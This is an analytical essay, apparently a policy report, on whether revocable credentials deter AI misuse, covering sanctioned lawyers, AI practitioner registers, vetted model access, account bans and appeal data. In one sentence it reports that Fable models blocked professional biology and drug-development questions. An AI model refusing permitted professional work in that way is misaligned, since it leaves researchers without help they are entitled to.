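*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. This increase is far too small to explain why American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. But the survey asked only whether people used AI, not how often, and firms that hire summer associates are probably not the solo practices that dominate Pfefferkorn's sample.

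Detection has also increased, though nobody has measured by how much. Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025, so the counts for earlier periods rely on cases he found later. He now gets referrals and uses automated searches. Opposing lawyers have learned that exposing a fake case can win them the argument, and judges have become better at recognizing one. In 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied".

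Sanctions and cases are also hard to compare because the two numbers are not independent. Charlotin counts court decisions that discuss hallucinations, so a judge who used to ignore bad citations and now writes orders about them raises both numbers, even if lawyers behave as before.

Repeat offenders are a more direct sign of failure. A federal judge in Colorado sanctioned the lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* in July 2025 and again in May 2026, noting that he had already faced sanctions for "this exact type of error". Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would stop citing made-up cases and cited more at the end of the next sentence. The lawyer probably used AI to write the apology and did not read it, rather than taking a calculated risk.

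Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and one of them, William Panichi, appeared four times within 30 days. These counts don't give a reoffending rate, because some of the repeated filings may have predated the first sanction and many of the other lawyers had had only a few months to offend again.

### People with no license to lose

People who represent themselves in court are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because they use the same AI tools and make the same errors but have no license to lose. If harsher discipline were making lawyers more careful, the number of invented-citation cases involving lawyers should have grown more slowly than the number involving unrepresented people.

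Pfefferkorn and Vaquill downloaded the database almost exactly a year apart, so their counts of American cases can be set side by side:

| | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 | 5.1 times |
| Unrepresented people | 160 | 885 | 5.5 times |
| Lawyers' share of the two | 42% | 40% | |

Cases involving lawyers grew only slightly more slowly than the others. If they had grown as fast, there would have been about 631 of them instead of 587. Small differences in how the two sources sorted the entries could account for much of that gap. On this evidence, the tougher sanctions of 2025 and 2026 had little or no effect on lawyers.

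The comparison could hide a larger effect. Courts expect more of lawyers than of people who represent themselves. As judges lost patience, they may have started writing orders about lawyers' errors that they would once have overlooked, while still forgiving unrepresented people. Recorded cases would then rise faster among lawyers even if lawyers' work had improved.

Comparing lawyers with unrepresented people could also exaggerate the effect of threatening lawyers' licenses. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that unrepresented people lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. If their use of AI grew faster than lawyers' use, their cases involving invented citations would have grown faster too, even without a threat to lawyers' licenses.

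People who represent themselves can also face consequences. In June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a complaint containing fabricated cases and ordered the person who filed it to pay the other side's costs. Losing a home or a child custody dispute can matter more to a litigant than a $3,000 fine does to a lawyer.

Most importantly, lawyers could lose their licenses throughout the period from 2023 to 2026, so the comparison tests whether stricter enforcement made a difference, not whether having a license does. To test the effect of a license, researchers would need to know how often people with and without licenses file invented citations when they use AI, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings either group makes.

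British figures show the same gap. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64 of 100 entries as involving unrepresented people and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed cases, and Lee, a barrister, warns that the figures do not establish which group makes more errors.

A better study would count invented citations instead of the decisions about them. Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with real court records. Researchers could use one to find invented cases, including those judges missed, in every brief filed in the Mississippi district before and after the two-year bans in *Withers*, and in briefs from a neighboring district over the same months. If fake citations fell more among lawyers in the Mississippi district than among lawyers in the neighboring one, but not among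 the Mississippi district's unrepresented litigants, the threat of losing the right to practice would be the most likely reason.

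## Whether AI practitioners and users could hold a revocable credential

Most people who build or use AI have no license that could be revoked for misuse. Some professional bodies want to create a public register of AI practitioners from which they could remove offenders. AI companies have created a different credential by giving vetted users revocable access to capabilities that other customers can't use. A register would mainly cover people who build and run AI systems, and most deliberate misusers probably do neither. Vetted access covers users, but the threat of losing it matters only to people who need those capabilities.

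### The British proposal

BCS, the UK's chartered body for computing, called for compulsory registration in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election. As Turner reports in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be 'Struck Off' Like Doctors?*, BCS wanted everyone with a significant role in IT to join a public register, including people who work in AI and leaders responsible for technology in health and defense. In practice, they would have to become chartered, as BCS expects of accountants. According to ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors*, BCS also wanted company boards to take advice from IT professionals before deploying AI.

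Chartered status is currently a certification. An applicant needs a supporter who knows their work, and a chartered assessor reviews the application. According to BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)*, successful applicants appear on a public register and get a five-year certificate of competence. BCS can withdraw the title, but its president, Alastair Revell, admitted that "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". He asked the next government to make chartered status a license to practice in key areas such as AI.

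BCS promised to set an example after the public inquiry into Horizon, the faulty accounting software that led the Post Office to prosecute hundreds of innocent branch managers. It would revoke the chartered status of any member who had broken its code of conduct. But a member who lost that status could still take another IT job.

By October 2025, BCS was focusing on a narrower group. The Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) describes its recommendation to make registration a condition of all public sector technology roles. BCS based this on a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82% of whom thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. Public support is strong, but people can easily support a register when a survey doesn't mention its costs, and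 their answers can't show whether a register would deter anyone. BCS also has an interest in the result, since it already runs a register.

In the meantime, the voluntary schemes have grown. BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* announces that the chartered standard now recognizes expertise in AI, and the Institute of Science and Technology (IST) runs a separate register for AI professionals. BCS also reports that the government has launched a consortium to expand the market for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. These checks could catch a bad product without affecting anyone's right to work.

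### What a register would need in order to deter

A register of AI practitioners would deter misuse only if four things were true:

1. Somebody can define the work that requires registration.
2. The law reserves that work for people on the register.
3. The people who might misuse AI are among them.
4. The body that runs the register removes offenders often enough to matter.

Defining the work is hard because AI developers have little in common. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) contrasts them with physicians, who share a history, a professional culture and the aim of helping patients. AI developers come from many disciplines, often work in large international teams, and build systems for almost any purpose. IST's register accepts people from technical, creative and philosophical backgrounds as long as AI is part of their professional practice, a criterion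 that a large share of office workers could now meet.

Mittelstadt suggests starting with developers of high-risk systems or systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. This would be much easier to enforce, because a police force knows when it is buying facial recognition and can ask who built it. But a narrow definition leaves most AI work, and most opportunities for misuse, outside the register.

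The second requirement is a law that stops unregistered people from doing the work. Mittelstadt points out that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, two of the largest computing societies, can do no more to a member than expel them. Because software developers generally don't need a license, an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt finds it odd that states license many professions but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgment. Hadley (2022) writes in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* that almost a quarter of American jobs, including driving a city bus, require a license.

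American attempts to license software engineers have mostly failed. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license them. The ACM opposed the idea, calling it "premature" and unlikely to make software better or more reliable. In 2013 a national council of engineering examiners introduced a licensing exam for software engineers, but only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019. Hadley concludes that licensing AI developers has poor prospects too.

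The exam's failure to attract more than 81 candidates shows that software engineers did not want an optional license, but not what would happen if the law required one. Few people will study for a difficult exam to get a license they don't need, and Hadley reports that even Texas had broad exemptions and little enforcement.

The ACM's objection is more serious because a licensing exam needs an agreed standard of competent work, and Mittelstadt found no such standard for AI development. Without one, an exam could keep good developers out of the profession without making the others any safer. Supporters can answer that medicine also began licensing before its standards were perfect, and that its codes improved after scandals. But physicians could usually tell from a patient's health whether a treatment had worked, while AI developers may never find out how their choices affected people.

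A government could require registration for its own technology jobs, as BCS now recommends, without needing a general licensing law. Someone struck off the register would lose access to public sector work but could move to a private company, much as brokers who left FINRA's supervision moved into insurance.

### Whom a register would reach

The third premise is the least convincing, at least for deliberate misuse. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails does not need a job in AI, so the threat of revoking AI developers' licenses would not deter them. Suppose that one in 20 deliberate misusers held a developer's license and that they did as much harm, on average, as the others. Even if the threat of losing the license deterred all of them, the harm from deliberate misuse would fall by only 5%.

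Defenders of a register can reply that a few insiders could do far more harm than the average scammer. An engineer might disable a model's safeguards or leak its weights. A negligent engineer might deploy a system that wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud, which is closer to what happened with Horizon and to what BCS had in mind. This is a good argument for registering people who run important systems, but not for using registration to stop scams.

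A state could license users as well to reach scammers, but it would have to check an enormous number of people to find a small number of criminals. A law requiring a license to use a chatbot would also be unlikely to stop someone already willing to commit fraud, especially if they could download an open-weight model.

The body running the register would also have to discipline the people on it. Medical boards take serious action against about one license in 1,200 a year, and a computing body would have more trouble finding the person responsible. Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one member of the team. A regulator could address this by requiring a registered person to approve each high-risk system and answer for it, as a lawyer who signs a brief answers for its citations no matter who wrote them.

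A required signature would make it easier to decide whom to punish, but that person might not be the right one. A company could give the job of signing to a junior employee who has no power to delay a release. Mittelstadt warns more generally that professional ethics directs attention to unethical individuals and away from the organizations that employ them. The signer would need the authority to refuse and some protection from being fired for refusing.

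Research on codes of conduct suggests that enforcement is essential. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that a code has no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless an organization builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. Hadley describes an experiment in which reading the ACM's code did not change how students and professionals responded to 11 ethical dilemmas in software. Participants faced no penalty for bad answers, so the experiment shows the weakness of a code without sanctions but not what a code with sanctions would do.

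### Private certifiers and free speech

Private certifiers can punish some conduct that a state board may have to tolerate. Suppose an American physician uses AI to make videos with false claims about vaccines and posts them publicly. A state medical board is part of the government, so the physician could argue that disciplining them for speech outside their practice violates the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference.

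Judish (2022), in *Professional Certification Bodies Should Uphold Public Trust by Enforcing Codes of Conduct*, argues that the First Amendment does not constrain private certifiers and protects their right to express their values by revoking certifications. The American Board of Medical Specialties, for example, lets its member boards discipline physicians for conduct unrelated to their practice that threatens the profession's trustworthiness. Judish advises a coalition of certifiers and so has an interest in defending their powers, but the distinction between government and private bodies is a basic part of American free speech law.

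A physician who lost a certification would still have a medical license, so the loss hurts most if a hospital or insurer requires the certification. Losing a certification would do little to affect an AI developer whose employer never asked for one.

A certifier that is free to punish speech could revoke the title of someone whose opinion was unpopular but correct, and that person would have fewer legal protections than in a dispute with a state board. If the certifier did this often, its title would lose value because professionals would be reluctant to depend on it.

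### Vetted access to stronger capabilities

An AI company is a private body too, but it controls something its users need for their work. Its ordinary safeguards block many requests that are useful to both attackers and defenders, such as requests for code that proves a software flaw is exploitable. In a restricted-access program, the company relaxes some safeguards for people it has vetted.

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is only for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides security users into three tiers, which now also include Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two tiers, and the company sets separate terms for biologists in *Request Trusted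 Access for Biology Research*.

| Program | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID; business details for organizations; description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of security testing and background checks on staff |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | The above, plus authority to test critical systems and a review involving the US government |
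| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Identity, intended use and risk; a hardware security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Security capabilities, intended use and risk |
| OpenAI, biology | Organizations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and controls on staff |

The checks for offensive security work are more like a professional assessment than an identity check. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if its business registration is at least a year old and it has two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs public information about its services and recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted test report. A firm whose testers lost their certifications might no longer qualify, so the certification requirement gives private certifications some of the force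 they otherwise lack.

Vetted users must also accept monitoring. Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although it exempts some organizations. OpenAI's biology terms require the customer organization to do some of the monitoring. It must name someone to oversee access and watch for insider threats, and it must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

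The reporting rule could reveal misuse that OpenAI would not find by itself. But OpenAI can respond to a report by ending the organization's access, so a laboratory that discovers a minor violation has a reason not to report it. Leniency toward organizations that report themselves would probably help, as with lawyers who admit to invented citations.

### Losing vetted access

Companies give themselves broad powers to end vetted access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm can also lose access if it uses the program to serve customers without separate approval. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or terminate access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for the security of its services or business.

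Users can lose access without misusing anything. An organization that exceeds Anthropic's limit on Red Team users loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval for Daybreak if they switch off the required account security or no longer have a suitable hardware key. They must then fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

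None of the companies' program pages describes a vetted user who lost access for misuse. It may have happened, since OpenAI gives instructions to people whose notice concerns a "policy decision". But such cases can't deter other users if the companies don't publicize them.

The publicly known losses mostly had other causes. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, apologized, and told them to reapply. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* relays a complaint from a subscriber, reportedly a member of OpenAI's cybersecurity program, whose account OpenAI closed in November 2026. OpenAI had not explained the closure by the following day, so it could have been a mistake or a response to misuse.

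The largest loss of access followed a US government order on June 12, 2026, that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

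The order affected vetted users unequally. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. About two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to supply some trusted American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

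Customers who had followed every rule lost access in June. This weakens the threat of revocation, because honest users may now expect to lose access even if they comply. A sensible security firm would also arrange a second supplier, and would then have less to fear from a ban because it could switch the same day.

### How vetted access compares with a license

The value of vetted access depends on how quickly the user can replace it. Suppose it saves a security testing firm 400 hours a month, worth $150 an hour. Losing access would cost the firm $60,000 a month, or $720,000 over a year. If another AI company approved the firm after two weeks, the firm would lose only about $30,000 plus the cost of switching. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is currently causing delays.

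Losing a credential from one AI company threatens a security firm less than losing every license threatens a physician, who then cannot legally practice. The firm can apply to a competitor, use an open-weight model, or go back to doing more of the work by hand. Anthropic also lets people it rejects keep using its generally available models and reapply after seven days, though removal for serious misuse could lead to a ban from those models too. The threat would be much greater if AI companies told one another whom they had removed and why.

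An AI company could withdraw access the day it finds a violation, without the hearings and standards of proof that slow down a licensing board. Skipping these steps is reasonable when someone is attacking a power grid, but it also makes the company more likely to cut off an honest researcher by mistake.

Giving access to an organization as a whole can also give colleagues a reason to watch one another. If a tester misuses the firm's account, everyone at the firm could lose access, and its managers know far more about the tester's assignments than the AI company does. By contrast, when a medical board revokes one physician's license, the physician's colleagues can still practice, so they have less to lose by ignoring misconduct.

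Low rates of misuse among vetted users would not show that the threat of removal deters them. A scammer is unlikely to apply for a program that demands a passport, a description of their work and perhaps a background check, so applicants are probably already more honest than other users. A company could test deterrence better by publicizing the removal of one organization and checking whether suspicious requests then fell among similar organizations still in the program.

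### A chemist with two accounts

Suppose a chemist works in a place that licenses chemists, and her laboratory has a vetted account for using a model in drug research. She uses that account honestly. At home, she opens another account under a false name and asks for help making an illegal drug, which she expects to sell for a $20,000 profit.

A licensed laboratory employee has good reason not to misuse an AI model through the laboratory's account, because the AI company knows which laboratory holds the account and the laboratory knows which employee is using it. If her license and career are worth $1,000,000 to her and misuse carries a 5% chance of losing them, its expected cost is $50,000, far more than she would gain.

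Suppose the company has a 50% chance of catching her on the anonymous account, and that she can replace the account for $51. Suppose also that somebody connects one in 1,000 closed accounts to a license holder and reports that person to the licensing body, which revokes the license. Her expected cost is then half of the $51 replacement cost plus half of the $1,000 expected loss from revocation, or about $526. The misuse is profitable even though the company is ten times as likely to catch her as on the laboratory's account. To make the expected cost equal her $20,000 profit, somebody would have to connect about one in 25 closed accounts to its owner's license.

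The anonymous account may give her less help. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models, because its Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. If her plan required capabilities available only to vetted users, she would have to either risk her career by using the laboratory's account or give up. Restricted access would then make the threat of losing her license effective, even though the licensing body did nothing new.

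But a trained chemist needs less help than an amateur and can correct many of a weaker model's mistakes herself. She could also use an open-weight model, while anyone who checked the laboratory's account would find only legitimate research. So the people with the most valuable licenses are often the ones who can most easily manage without vetted access.

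## How AI companies close accounts, and how often they are wrong

Most people who use a model have no license or vetted access to lose, so an AI company can only take away their ordinary account. Companies do this far more often than any regulator disciplines license holders. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while American medical boards took about 1,200 serious actions in all of 2023. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of those bans were for misuse, or how many were mistakes. Little research has examined whether the threat of a ban changes behavior. The best experiment comes from Twitter, where a warning about suspension reduced hateful language by about 10% for one week.

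### From a flag to a ban

Software does most of the initial detection of misuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists tools including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as harassment or fraud), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from its own Claude models. Each detects a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once while the user chats. OpenAI also has investigators who search for accounts that could be used for scams, according to its European report for 2024.

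Even an accurate classifier flags many innocent users, because most users are innocent. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users misuse a model, and a classifier flags 90% of them along with 1% of everybody else. It flags 90 misusers and 999 innocent users, so more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts are innocent. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent accounts and none of the misusers, the company bans 90 misusers and about 10 innocent users.

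OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation, or find a violation that warrants a ban. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, may bring in an employee when the confidence of its automated review is too low.

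Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in early 2026, so it is unlikely to have given every ban much human attention. Spending ten minutes on each would have required about 1,300 people working eight hours a day, including weekends. Software probably closed most of these accounts without anyone reading the conversations. That may be good enough for a batch of accounts opened by a bot, but it's riskier for a novelist whose crime scene could be mistaken for a real plan.

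The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and bans people only for "egregious behavior". Its software records each account's violations and automatically sends warnings that the account could be closed. According to OpenAI's help pages, some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem, and a user who misses it may lose the account permanently.

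OpenAI can immediately revoke access for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan violence. It may also close the person's other accounts, and it contacts the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The prospect of police involvement gives that person a much stronger reason to stop than losing access to a chatbot does.

Anthropic counts violations across a business customer's entire API account, so a firm whose product has thousands of users may get a warning because of what a few of them typed. The firm then has a reason to find those users and cut them off.

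A banned Anthropic user can still log in to reach the appeal form, export their data or delete the account, although the company may limit the export depending on the violation. This means a wrongful ban does less harm, but bans may also deter misuse slightly less, since users who can recover their work have less to lose.

OpenAI aims to finish reviewing appeals within ten business days. It has said that a person reads appeals against terminations, but that person works for the company that imposed the ban. OpenAI also warns that people who misuse the complaints process may face further action, which could discourage an honest user who isn't sure what they did wrong.

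### Surveillance plans drafted with ChatGPT

AI companies publish threat reports about some of the serious misuse they find. Anthropic (2026) lists one on what it calls the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the company banning people who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies.

One user asked ChatGPT for help with project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system to track travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk by comparing transport bookings with police records.

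OpenAI's models did not carry out the surveillance in either case, and the company could not confirm that anyone had used the tools. The bans may have interrupted some paperwork without stopping any monitoring. A banned user could also easily finish a proposal with another company's model or by hand.

These bans were probably not much of a personal threat to the users. The first user may already have been risking a ban by hiding their location to reach ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI does not offer it. OpenAI did not name the users, so they avoided the public disgrace that a struck-off lawyer suffers. If they were working for a government, their employer probably cared more about the proposal than about a breach of an American company's terms.

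The report could still deter others by showing that OpenAI notices such requests. It could also teach them to word their requests more carefully. OpenAI selected the cases and called them a "limited snapshot", so they can't be used to estimate how often it catches state-linked users.

### Anthropic's ban statistics

Every six months Anthropic (2026) publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many appeals it has received and how many bans it has overturned. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures:

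| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

In early 2026, Anthropic issued about eight times as many bans as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many. It may have started banning people more aggressively and made more mistakes, or it may have become more generous on appeal. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, though one might expect it to rise if mistakes had become much more common. But a wave of bans on automated accounts, whose owners rarely appeal, could have hidden such a rise.

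Anthropic's totals for banned accounts combine violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the supported-regions rule, with no breakdown. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who uses Claude to write malware. The totals also count accounts, not people, so a spammer who opens 500 accounts can add 500 bans.

Anthropic has changed how it describes its ban counts, which makes them harder to compare over time. Its report for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the one after it mentioned only violations of the usage policy. The two reports since then also name the terms of service and the region rule. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans, or it may only have described the same count more fully. But the jump in early 2026 came between two reports with the same description.

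Anthropic publishes a separate number alongside its bans for only one serious kind of misuse, child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. Even if every report had led to a ban on a different account, those bans would make up only 0.13% of the total. The rest could have been for anything from fraud to a user logging in while traveling.

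The 11% of appeals that succeeded is not an error rate either. Only about one banned user in 29 appealed, and people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Let O be the number of overturned bans, B the number of bans, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic never reinstates anyone who broke the rules, the share of bans that are wrong is:

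e = O ÷ (B × a × s)

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it overturns on appeal. If every wrongly banned user appeals and wins, these figures imply an error rate of 0.37%. If half of them appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the rate is 1.5%, or 168,000 accounts in six months. If only a tenth appeal, with the same success rate, it is 7.4%, or 840,000 accounts. The last case is plausible because many users would rather open a new account or switch to a competitor than appeal.

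The true error rate could also be below 0.37%, because some of the overturned bans may have been correct but were lifted out of leniency. A better estimate would require an independent review of a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

### What other companies publish

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving critics these numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has figures for government data requests and child safety, including 126,597 reports to the same American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, but no worldwide total of bans or appeals. The campaign website No AI Lockout has also pointed out this gap. Google and Microsoft do not appear to publish comparable totals for their AI services.

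OpenAI reports figures to European regulators, but they cover only the EU. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content. Its suspension figures therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's bans, which are terminations.

It's impossible to say which company bans the most users for a given amount of misuse, or which makes the most mistakes. A low number of bans could come from well-behaved users, careful reviewers or poor detection.

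### Mass bans and their reversal

In February 2026 Google cut off many users of Antigravity, its AI coding product, because they had connected their Google accounts to outside tools such as OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some of them were paying $250 a month. Users received only a one-line notice that Google had disabled the service "for violation of Terms of Service", with no warning email, grace period or obvious way to appeal.

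Google said that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had degraded the service for everyone else. But in the statement quoted by VentureBeat, it admitted that some of these users had not known about the rule. One of them, in the forum thread *Account banned for using opencode, I didn't know*, said they had followed a YouTube video and promised not to do it again. A Google employee replied that Google was automatically unbanning all the affected accounts.

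On February 27 Google restored access for everyone it had banned. PiunikaWeb reported that Google kept the rule but named the prohibited tools in its FAQ, recommended an API key for people who want to use them, and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. This was a sensible correction, and naming the tools may well prevent more violations than the bans did.

Google was enforcing a real rule, but OpenAI has suspended people who broke none. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status record, shows that the company incorrectly suspended some users on June 5, 2026, and restored their access within three hours. In another thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, users reported more mistaken deactivations around June 25. OpenAI restored one user's account with an apology, writing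 that it had "incorrectly deactivated" it.

Appealing quickly may have been a disadvantage. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that OpenAI restored people who had waited, while those who had already appealed and lost stayed banned. An OpenAI employee replied that Madbaron was banned a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the ban manually, so there may have been a good reason for it. But the employee confirmed that support staff cannot reverse a final decision or start a second review. If the first reviewer makes a mistake, an innocent user has no further recourse within the company.

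A company can also lock out people it doesn't suspect of anything. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, which affects even members whose own accounts are in good standing. They can ask for a review, but they can't use Claude through that organization in the meantime. As with vetted access, this may encourage a small team to watch its members. But in a company with 5,000 employees, most of the people who lose access could not have known about the problem.

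Wrongful bans do surprisingly little to weaken deterrence, though. If q is the chance that a user loses the account despite following the rules, misuse raises the risk only from q to p, and the condition for deterrence becomes:

g < (p − q) × L

Suppose Anthropic wrongly banned 168,000 of 50 million honest users. An honest user's chance of being banned, q, would then be about 0.3%, and subtracting that from a 50% chance of catching a misuser would barely change it. The main argument against wrongful bans is the harm to people who lose their work and tools. But users who read forum threads about mistaken bans may think q is much higher than it is.

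### Reasons and appeals under European law

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service that closes an account because of something the user provided must give clear and specific reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. It must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term at issue, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision.

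Google's one-line notice contained far less than Article 17 requires, but the article may not have applied, since Google objected to the software people were using, not to anything they wrote. A ban for signing up from an unsupported country could fall outside the article for the same reason. The article also exempts deceptive bulk advertising, so companies don't have to explain their decisions to spammers.

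Online platforms, a narrower group of hosting services, must also run a complaints system. Article 20, as reproduced by Prighter, gives users at least six months to complain and requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way.

It isn't clear how much of a chatbot these duties cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts cloud services as hosting, and a chatbot that saves conversations also stores what its users give it. But Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the act. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function but leaves open how ordinary chat, which is how most people use ChatGPT, will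 be treated.

OpenAI must comply with the new duties by January 2027. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), they include yearly risk assessments, independent audits and giving approved researchers access to data. None of these gives a banned user a hearing, but auditors or researchers might be able to find out how often OpenAI closes accounts by mistake.

Appeals on other online platforms suggest that outside review would make a difference. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, which concerned Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People probably take only their stronger cases that far,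 and many of these decisions were about single posts rather than whole accounts. But Anthropic's own reviewers made all the decisions behind its 11% figure, and outside reviewers might well have reinstated more people.

A professional disciplinary hearing offers the accused far more protection than AI companies' procedures for closing accounts. But a full medical board case in California takes three years, and a scammer with an AI account could do a lot of damage in that time. It makes sense for a company to close the account first, provided that someone then considers the user's side.

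Anyone can read why the English tribunal struck Kumar off, but when an AI company bans a fraudster, usually only the fraudster knows, so the ban does little to deter other people. Companies can fairly refuse to explain how a classifier works because the details would show people how to avoid detection, but that doesn't justify refusing to tell users which rule they broke.

### Whether a warning changes behavior

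In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether the threat of losing an account makes people follow the rules. In July 2020 they collected 600,000 tweets containing words from a dictionary of hateful language. They picked out 5,754 people with new accounts who had posted these tweets and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. Twitter suspended 59 within two weeks.

Yildirim and colleagues ran their experiment on the followers of 27 of these suspended users. They chose 4,327 followers who had used hateful words in at least 3% of their recent tweets and randomly divided them into seven groups. One group received no tweet. Each of the other six got a different public tweet warning that somebody they followed had been suspended, apparently for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them. The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had created,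 each with about 100 followers.

Before the experiment, about 7% of an average participant's tweets contained hateful language. In the week after a warning, this share fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 10%. The researchers' own center, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics (2021), reported that the effect had disappeared a month later. Politely worded warnings seemed to work best, with reductions of 15% to 20%, but the differences between the messages were too small to be sure that politeness was the reason.

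The experiment assigned warnings at random, so it gives much better evidence of cause than a comparison of Twitter before and after a policy change. It also isolates the effect of perceived risk, because the warnings did not make Twitter any more likely to suspend anyone, and people changed their behavior only because of what they had read.

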